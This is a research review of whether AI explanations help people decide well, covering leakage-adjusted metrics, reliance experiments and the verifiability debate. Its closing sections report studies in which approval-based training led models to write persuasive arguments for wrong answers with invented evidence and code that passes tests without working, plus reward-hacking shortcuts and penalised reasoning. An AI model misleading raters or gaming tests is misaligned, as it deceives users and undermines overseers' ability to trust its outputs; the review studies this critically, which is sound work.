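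This is plausible, since most people can tell whether a book review is favourable. The results for hotel reviews are harder to interpret because random highlights produced most of the benefit of real ones. Random highlights add no information about whether a review is fake beyond what the review already contains. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or follow the AI's prediction more often. If explanations can help in this way, those with low information value may still be useful, and the framework's forecasts are less certain than they appear. The participants also read complete reviews rather than grouped ones, so the benchmarks are not strict upper limits.

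Guo and colleagues also tested explanations of a model's internal features. They trained two small language models, one on toxic internet comments and one on harmless ones. The task was to read a prompt and a reply and decide which model had written the reply. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. Each explanation listed one to five of the most important features, with a short description of each.

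With three features listed, the explanation alone gave an ideal agent nearly all the information it needed. The judges did much worse. Their accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and it rose by only 2, 3 and 4 points with three, four and five features respectively.

A language model, Qwen3-14B, simulated all of these judges, and it had also written the descriptions of the features. In the instructions printed in the paper, only the version with features told the model that it was a security analyst, so the explanation was not the only difference between the versions. The audit is a useful demonstration of how to find information that a reader fails to use, but it is not evidence about how human auditors would perform.

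### Explanations that only restate the answer

Researchers who study language models have worked on a narrower version of this problem. In the simplest tests of simulatability, the observer has to predict the answer that the explanation supports, so an explanation that said only "the answer is yes" would get full marks.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. Their observer was T5, a small language model, which predicted each answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it could get the answer from the explanation alone, they classed the explanation as leaking. They then calculated how much explanations improved on the question alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two:

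LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten lower it by 20. The ordinary average is a gain of 25 points, but the LAS is only (30 − 20)/2 = 5.

Hase and colleagues point out that a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious, so leaking is not in itself a fault. About 85 per cent of the explanations that people had written for a set of common-sense questions leaked the answer. The human explanations scored 14.7 on LAS, and the best model's scored 10.3. Another model's explanations let the observer predict 81 per cent of answers but scored −7.1, worse than no explanation. Crowdworkers' ratings of explanations did not track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating for an explanation was that it leaked the answer.

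Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compared each explanation with a vacuous one that merely joins the question and answer into a sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Their measure rests on conditional V-information, the extra information that a given type of model can extract from one text when it already has another. If *y* is the answer, *r* the explanation and *b* the vacuous sentence, then:

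REV = log *g*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *g*′(*y* | *b*)

Here *g* and *g*′ are the probabilities that two trained models give to the answer, with and without the explanation respectively. If the explanation raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, REV is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A score of zero means the explanation added no information beyond the vacuous sentence.

REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human judges did, but LAS did not. However, REV measures how well an explanation supports the answer given, even when that answer is wrong, and does not measure whether the explanation's claims are true. Google's LaMDA answered fewer common-sense questions correctly than GPT-3 (59 per cent against 77 per cent), yet its reasoning had a higher average REV score (0.99 against 0.92).

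Both corrections for leakage were unreliable. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested them on questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. On average, REV was higher for explanations that merely stated the answer (0.15) than for ones that listed the relevant facts (−0.04). LAS is undefined for a set of bare answers, because it averages the results for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and bare answers all leak.

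In Jiang and colleagues' own method, a small model finds the words that reveal the answer. The researchers then make copies of the explanation in which those words point to other answers, and train an evaluator to ignore whatever differs between the copies. By this method, the lists of facts scored 0.115 and the bare answers scored 0.038. Adding the answer to the facts raised their score only to 0.119.

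Newer tests, including the one by Mayne and colleagues, always show the observer the model's original answer, so an explanation that only restates it adds nothing. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) do this and then ask the observer to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Across three models, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, and quoting the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17. Justifications written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points. One model's reasoning was also a good guide to other models' answers, so much of the benefit of reasoning came from what it revealed about the passage.

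The results depend heavily on the task and the observer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a similar test in which ordinary models' explanations did not help any of five observers. Models trained to give better explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Observers may also ignore the explanation and solve the problem themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models often predicted a text classifier's output well from the category names alone. Hiding the names reintroduced leakage. When the observer saw only labels such as "Class 1", an "explanation" that only revealed the category's real name beat every genuine method tested. The researchers recommend including such a giveaway in any comparison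 of this kind, as a warning that a high score may be meaningless.

Most of these tests measure how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer. REV and Jiang and colleagues' method measure how well it supports a given answer, which may be the correct one. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, come closer to measuring help with the question itself. They give weaker models the beginning of a reasoning trace and check whether they then reach the correct answer. To make sure the traces weren't simply giving the answer away, they repeated the test with traces cut off before the answer first appeared, and their ranking of 12 models stayed broadly the same. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, came second to last. But they used only problems that the large models had solved, so the test does not measure whether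 a trace that leads to a wrong answer would mislead its reader.

None of these measures depends on what a particular person knows. A quotation from the second sentence of the clause might score very well on all of them and still be useless to a tenant who has just read that sentence.

### When visible reasoning crowds out what people know

People sometimes know things that the AI does not, and an explanation is harmful if it makes them neglect that knowledge. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct initial or final decision.

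For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, as if they had met the candidate. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating, which was the most important of the three in the formula that determined the correct answers.

A third of the participants saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. Another third also saw brief reasoning, and the rest saw a longer version with three arguments for the same conclusion.

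| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy once people had the rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Everyone did better with the extra rating and followed the AI less. But people who saw reasoning still followed the AI more often than people who saw none, even though they knew what information it lacked and had already made their own decision. Their accuracy also improved less, and this difference was statistically significant for both brief (*p* = 0.04) and extensive reasoning (*p* = 0.002). Shortening the reasoning did not clearly change how often people agreed with the AI.

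Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning led people to use less of their own knowledge. Their evidence is good but less direct than it seems. They measured each group's gain relative to its own accuracy on the first 20 candidates, where they report that seeing the reasoning had modestly helped. The smaller gain in the group that saw the reasoning may therefore partly reflect higher accuracy at the start rather than lower accuracy later. Agreement rates alone cannot settle the matter either, since agreeing more often with the AI does no harm when the AI is right. Still, it is hard to see why an explanation of how the AI weighed education and experience should make anyone less willing to use a rating that the AI never saw.

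The task was also artificial, with three numbers per candidate and a correct answer set by a formula. A real manager might hold on to an impression from an interview more firmly than participants held on to a number on a screen, or might be more impressed by reasoning in professional terms.

### Explaining what people have missed

If an explanation is valuable for what it adds to a person's knowledge, designers could choose its content accordingly. Ordinary feature scores, such as those from the SHAP method, show how much each input pushed the prediction up or down. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP to show how each input affects the value of the prediction to someone who has already made a decision. In an online experiment, people who saw these scores alongside the ordinary ones reduced their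 errors by more than people who saw only the ordinary scores or no explanation. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies the same idea to text by training a language model to point out useful signals that decision-makers have not used.

These methods need a record of what people decide without help, which mostly shows the gaps people share. If most tenants overlook the second sentence of the clause, a chatbot could learn to quote it, but it could not learn from their decisions that this tenant has a letter from the landlord promising not to raise the rent. Chen and colleagues suggest studying assistants that ask people what they know before making a recommendation, but asking would help here only if the tenant remembered the letter and realised it mattered.

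## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can help people only if they lack relevant information or fail to use what they have. The most useful experiments on whether explanations do help compare people who see an AI's answer and explanation with people who see only the answer. In most of these experiments, the two groups decide about equally well. A few have found that explanations help, in one case by a wide margin, and researchers disagree about why the results differ.

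### The early record

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) gave each of 300 people one of two prediction tasks. Half read short descriptions of people from American census data and judged whether each had a high income. The other half judged whether criminal defendants had reoffended within two years. On each task, a third of the participants had no help, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. The rule named a few features that were enough to produce the prediction, largely regardless of the other features.

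On the income task, the AI was right about 84 per cent of the time. Its predictions made people more accurate, but adding the rule made no significant further difference (*p* = 0.28). On the reoffending task, where the AI was right 69 per cent of the time, neither the predictions nor the rules had a significant effect. People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, and the rules did not make them noticeably better at this. Only 14 of the 200 people who had the AI's help were more accurate than the AI.

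People who saw AI predictions of income with explanations did clearly better than people who had no help. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that they could reasonably have attributed this improvement to the explanations if they had not also tested a group that saw only the predictions.

Some earlier experiments had found that explanations improved decisions, but only when the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. An explanation can then raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering logic questions. People helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation,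 whether or not it was right.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations.

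The 106 experiments produced 370 effect sizes, which Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe as 370 studies. The result is weaker evidence about explanations than it may seem, because it mainly compares experiments that showed explanations with others that did not, and these could differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. An average effect near zero could also result from some explanations helping and others doing harm. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI, so few of the explanations would have resembled the fluent paragraphs that chatbots now write.

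### Two later analyses

One possible reason for the disappointing results is that participants rarely had a chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, people who saw explanations did worse than the better of person and AI alone (*g* = −0.31, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.48 to −0.11). With feedback, they seemed to do better (*g* = 0.3), though the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

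Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people when the AI is reliable, and that explanations mainly help people who can learn this. The idea is plausible, but the positive estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes, and none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Feedback is not enough by itself, because Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still made no difference.

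A more recent analysis seems more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI, decided which to include and extracted the results. By late October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Compared with working unaided, people improved more with AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

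However, this comparison is with people who had no AI. If an AI is better than the people it advises, an explanation that only makes them agree with it more often will increase their improvement over working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues did find larger improvements where the AI was better than the people. They report the advantage of explanations only when the baseline is people working alone, not when it is the better of person and AI. They also tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and describe these results as exploratory. The update is therefore a reason to run more experiments with answer-only controls, but it does not overturn the results of experiments that already had them.

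### More agreement, similar accuracy

The older experiments mostly tested rules, highlights and feature scores. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations from GPT-4o. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether people in census data had high incomes, and the other half predicted whether secondary-school students had passed a course. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

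A quarter of the participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared a few words at a time, as in a chatbot, partly to discourage people from skipping it. GPT-4o was right about 70 per cent of the time.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make decisions worse, but they found no significant difference in accuracy between the four groups (*p* = 0.44). The explanations affected how often people followed the AI, but the neutral ones had the clearest effect. People seem to have found the extremely persuasive ones less convincing, and took longer to decide after reading them.

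In an exploratory analysis, the increase in agreement was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Because the AI was usually right, agreeing with it more often should still raise accuracy, but only slightly. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, for example, and people accept both right and wrong answers 5 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. With 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small. The lack of a significant change therefore doesn't rule out an effect on accuracy, but any benefit was probably small and could have come from people agreeing more often rather than judging better.

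In the hiring experiment, seeing the AI's reasoning similarly made people agree with it more, although it lacked information they had. In the MIT Solve experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals, and recommendations with explanations improved their decisions no more than recommendations without them.

### A small gain from agreeing more often

A study of used-car prices did find a significant benefit. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people in Germany and Austria 16 listings each and asked whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts provided the reference judgements. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each listing from its photographs and specifications, and the researchers selected the listings so that the model was right about 12 of the 16. Half of the participants also read an explanation of the verdict.

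In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised the share of correct final decisions by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers had predicted an improvement, so they used a one-sided test, which was significant (*p* = 0.025). The conventional two-sided confidence interval only just reaches zero. They call the outcome "appropriate reliance", but in this experiment it is the same as the share of correct final decisions.

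| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The same calculation with these figures gives 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 points, which matches the reported gain. The entire gain came from people following right advice more often. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice grew from 9.9 to 12.3 points, but that increase could easily be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad.

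This may still have benefited the participants. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of judging reliance. People rely appropriately by outcome if they accept the AI's answer when it turns out to be right and reject it when it turns out to be wrong. They rely appropriately by strategy if they follow whichever is more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgement. Even the most accurate group judged only 66.9 per cent of listings correctly, while accepting every AI verdict would have given 75 per cent, so agreeing more was the right strategy. But the same explanations would do little to protect them if they used a worse AI.

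As another form of explanation, Mishra and colleagues showed half of the participants what GPT-5.1 had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict. When these two assessments agreed, participants who saw them followed correct verdicts more often than those who did not (80.0 per cent against 70.8) but overruled wrong ones less often (25.0 per cent against 37.5). When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference.

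The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement gave no information about whether the verdict was right. Participants could not have known this. Two independent appraisals that agree are usually better evidence than one, but the same model had produced both of these and could have repeated its own mistake.

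### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The strongest recent evidence that explanations can help comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. One group of 20 students saw only its answers. The others also saw the probability the model gave to each option, an explanation written by an expert, or one written by the model.

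| What people saw | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The model's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with showing the answer alone. About 16 of these points came from people accepting the AI's right answers more often, and the other 8 from people reaching the right answer more often when the AI was wrong. A general willingness to agree with the AI cannot explain this pattern, because it would have made people correct the AI's mistakes less often. Only the group that read the model's explanations exceeded the AI's accuracy of 60 per cent.

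The experiment was small, with recovery in 38 cases out of 80 against 22. Cohen and colleagues report an identical test statistic for accuracy and for recovery, which looks like a copying error and leaves the strength of the evidence on recovery unclear. They did not include a group without AI, so they could not tell whether students with explanations also did better than they would have alone. Even so, the effect on accuracy is too large to dismiss.

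Cohen and colleagues found no similar effect with visual puzzles, in which people see a grid of shapes with one panel missing and choose which of eight panels completes the pattern. They again selected the puzzles so that the AI answered about six in ten correctly. Among the 100 students who took part, those without help solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, while the groups with AI help solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference.

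Students who read a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2 per cent of its mistakes, compared with 37.5 per cent for students who saw probabilities. The differences in recovery between the groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055), so the result does not establish that explanations made people worse at noticing errors in visual tasks.

In a smaller study of 27 students, the explanations increased confidence but not accuracy. Students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation or heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

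Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best kind of help depends on the task. Perhaps people can easily check a verbal argument against a verbal question, but struggle to match a paragraph about shapes to a picture. However, the experiments also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles, and was so poor at counting shapes that the researchers sometimes gave it the numbers. ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the logic questions. Better writing or reasoning may therefore account for some of the difference in results.

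The type of task also cannot explain why the model's explanations of the logic questions were much more useful than the experts'. Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study, in which explanations had not improved performance. If both sets of explanations covered the same questions, some difference in their content must have contributed to the gap.

### Can people check the answer?

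Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* had already proposed a way to reconcile results like these. They argued that an explanation helps a person make a better decision than either the person or the AI could make alone only to the extent that it lets the person check the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through, and the person has to decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, the person can only trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is quick even when finding a path would take a long time.

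Suppose people can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solve the problem themselves when it is not. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and people would solve a share *h* of the remaining problems, then:

Accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*

Suppose an AI is right 60 per cent of the time, and a person accepts its correct answers, rejects its mistakes and solves half of the rejected problems alone. Their combined accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 per cent. Even a poor AI can help, because people lose only time when they reject its mistakes.

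Most explanations don't make an answer nearly this easy to verify. A highlighted path that crosses a wall shows that the path is wrong, but another path might still exist. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is closest. A drawing of the path to one exit would not be enough to answer the question, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two. The chatbot's original explanation of the lease has the same weakness.

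In many tasks, even a good explanation does not let people check the AI's answer. For example, nobody can confirm from a defendant's age and record whether that person will reoffend. In other tasks, the explanation can be plausible when the answer is wrong, as when an AI labels a film review positive and highlights its praise, though the review ends in disappointment. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and someone who notices the bad reason may then reject the answer.

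Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. They judged that in five of these, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. The five tests covered mazes, trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could interact with the AI. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and it was unclear whether the explanations helped in those three, because people also did well when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

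This pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they presumably already knew the results. If an explanation helps people, it is easy to decide afterwards that it must have let them check the answer.

Checking an AI's answers also takes some skill. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on both fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds. On the reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate without help and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they were 81 per cent accurate without help and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are better at deciding when to trust the AI.

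### When the evidence is already available

If checking is what matters, explanations should add less when people can easily check the answer another way. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this from a fact-checking experiment. For each of eight claims, 208 people saw an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents they could open with a click. The AI was right about half of the claims. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and the certainty in words. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

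| What people saw | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People in every group used the AI's correct verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones, with no statistically significant differences between groups. They named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else they saw. Without an explanation, 83 per cent of people opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent in the groups that had one. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking without making people noticeably better or worse at deciding when to use the AI.

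Warren and colleagues first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true or false. They changed the question after a pilot in which people often focused on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. This suggests that people will check evidence when it is easy to reach. But every group in the main experiment had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents improved decisions.

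### The objection from information value

Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can help people even if it doesn't let them verify the answer, because it can show them when to rely on their own knowledge. In their view, verification is essential only if an explanation has to reveal the truth about the case directly.

Suppose a chatbot is right about 90 per cent of short rent clauses and 30 per cent of long ones, while tenants are right about 70 per cent of both. If half of all clauses are short, the chatbot is right 60 per cent of the time overall. Suppose it then adds a note to each answer stating how reliable it is on clauses of that length. Tenants can't use the note to verify an answer, but if they follow the chatbot on short clauses and their own judgement on long ones, they will be right 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80 per cent of the time, which is better than either could do alone.

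Fok and Weld could accept most of this. They give the example of a photographer who overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow, knowing that it tends to fail there. They treat this as knowledge of the AI's past performance rather than as an explanation. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as an explanation. If a note about reliability counts, the claim that only verifiable explanations help is too strong.

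Some experimental evidence also supports the objection. Guo and colleagues found that adapted feature scores reduced people's errors, although Fok and Weld regard feature scores as a typical example of explanations that do not allow verification.

### What each view explains

| Result | Verifiability | Information value |
|---|---|---|
| No gain in predicting income or reoffending | Explains it, because nothing shown could confirm the prediction | Does not explain it, because people did worse than the AI and had room to improve |
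| No gain in judging the sentiment of reviews | Explains it, because highlights do not settle the question | Explains it, because the explanations added little to what people knew |
| Random highlights helped people spot fake hotel reviews | Does not explain it | Explains why there was room to improve, but not why random highlights helped |
| Large gain on logic questions | Explains it only if people could check the explanations | Allows for it, but does not predict it |
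| No gain on visual puzzles | Explains it only if the explanations were too hard to check | Does not explain it, because there was plenty of room to improve |
| No effect on fact-checking when documents were available | Explains it, because people could check the documents | Explains it, because the explanations drew on the same documents |

The results on logic questions and visual puzzles are the hardest for the verifiability view to explain. Fok and Weld classified the written explanations of logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' study as not allowing verification. Yet six years after that study, explanations of the same kind of question produced the largest gain of any experiment discussed here. Visual puzzles look like good candidates for verification, because a person can test a proposed rule against each row of the grid. A defender of the view could reply that ChatGPT-5's arguments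 were easier to check than the experts' and that rules about shapes are hard to follow in words. Both replies are reasonable, but they account for the results only after the fact. To test the view properly, researchers would have to measure how easily people can check each explanation before finding out whether it improves decisions.

Guo and colleagues' framework does better at identifying tasks on which explanations are unlikely to help, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. But people had much to gain on both the logic questions and the visual puzzles, and explanations helped with only one. The framework can measure how much an explanation could help, but not why people take advantage of one explanation and not another.

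People who read reasons tend to accept more of the AI's answers, which helps them if the AI is usually right. This can explain the small gain on car prices and the extra agreement that Marusich and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues observed, so neither view is needed for those results. The logic questions are different because people who read explanations accepted more right answers and also recovered from more wrong ones. That result is the most important to replicate, with more people and with explanations from several models.

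## Explanations from systems trained to win approval

Most experiments on explanations don't vary how the model was trained. But training shapes how a model explains its answers, and rewarding explanations that people like could make them more convincing without making the answers any better. The argument for this worry has three premises.

Premise 1: Developers train models to give responses that human raters score highly.

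Premise 2: Raters cannot always tell a sound explanation from one that is merely convincing.

Premise 3: When raters cannot tell, a model can sometimes win more approval by becoming more convincing than by being right more often.

Conclusion: Training on approval can favour convincing explanations over sound ones.

### How far the premises hold

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores that a response could receive: one for its actual correctness, one from a human rater and one from a reward model. Developers want responses to be correct, but checking may take several experts with no time limit. Instead, developers usually collect a verdict from one person in a hurry. Even that is too expensive to collect for every response during training, so they train a reward model to imitate such verdicts and use its scores instead.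 The reward model will tend to learn the raters' mistakes along with their good judgement.

Developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Approval matters much less in this training, but rewarding correct answers does not in itself make the reasoning easy to follow. In Roytburg and colleagues' test, for example, the most accurate model was among the worst at producing reasoning that weaker models could use.

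Premise 2 has good support on hard questions. Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines more after reading deceptive explanations. In Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones regardless of what they read. The premise is much weaker when answers are easy to check, such as a path drawn through a maze.

Premise 3 is the least certain. If a model is right with probability *p*, and raters approve a share *H* of its right answers and *F* of its wrong ones, then:

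Approval = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Suppose a chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time, and raters approve 80 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is 74 per cent. If its accuracy rises to 80 per cent, approval rises to 76 per cent. If its accuracy stays at 70 per cent but it becomes more persuasive, so that raters approve 90 per cent of its right answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones, approval rises to 84 per cent.

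Each extra point of accuracy raises approval by only *H* − *F* points, which is 0.2 in this example. The gain would be 0.9 if raters approved 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Raters who are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones therefore reward accuracy only weakly. But what a model learns also depends on how hard each improvement is to learn. A model that can easily learn the right answers may win approval that way even from poor raters, so experiments are needed to settle whether premise 3 holds.

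### An early test with human raters

Wen and colleagues trained two small models of about seven billion parameters each, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

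For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests, because the students in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs people accepted | Judgements that were mistaken |
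|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. People who are wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on questions with two options do worse than random guessing.

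The models' arguments for wrong answers also changed after training. They contained invented evidence both before and after, but before training this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument could begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments no longer switched sides, and the invented evidence included plausible statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the students wrote.

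Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than this kind of training in general.

### Problems with the evidence

Three researchers who set out to build on this result, which was widely cited as a case of ordinary training producing misleading explanations, found serious flaws in the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, they report that the reward models for the question task were given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

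The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens (short pieces of text) of passages that averaged about 5,000. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether these fragments were enough to answer the questions, and it rated them insufficient in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. A model cannot learn to answer correctly without the necessary information, however good its raters are. In the critics' own training runs, the model learned to choose the same option about 98 per cent of the time.

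The critics then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, but showed the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. They also used a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but again hid the passage from the reward model and showed the model in training only part of it, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

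This is a strong objection to treating Wen and colleagues' result as evidence about ordinary training. But it applies to only one of the three settings, and the critics did not repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which is a smaller fault.

The original team replied that raters with little time cannot check long documents either, and that cutting texts short is common in training software. The reply has some merit, because nobody may be able to supply the missing passage on the questions where people most need an AI's help. But the experiment shows what happens when neither the rater nor the model has the information needed to answer correctly, an extreme case of premise 3. The corrected run suggests that training on approval may improve accuracy a great deal if the model can find the right answer and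 the rater can recognise it.

Liang and colleagues' later shopping experiment avoids these faults and supports the conclusion, since training on immediate ratings led to worse purchases than training on hindsight ratings. But language models supplied the ratings during training, so this experiment also did not use human raters throughout. The critics of Wen and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products optimised for their users' feedback. They doubt that the 2024 experiment measures how strong the incentive is when the feedback comes from hired raters.

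### What a penalty on written reasoning did

Scores that come from a program can also distort an explanation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Google measured the effect in a small run that was not part of any production model, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

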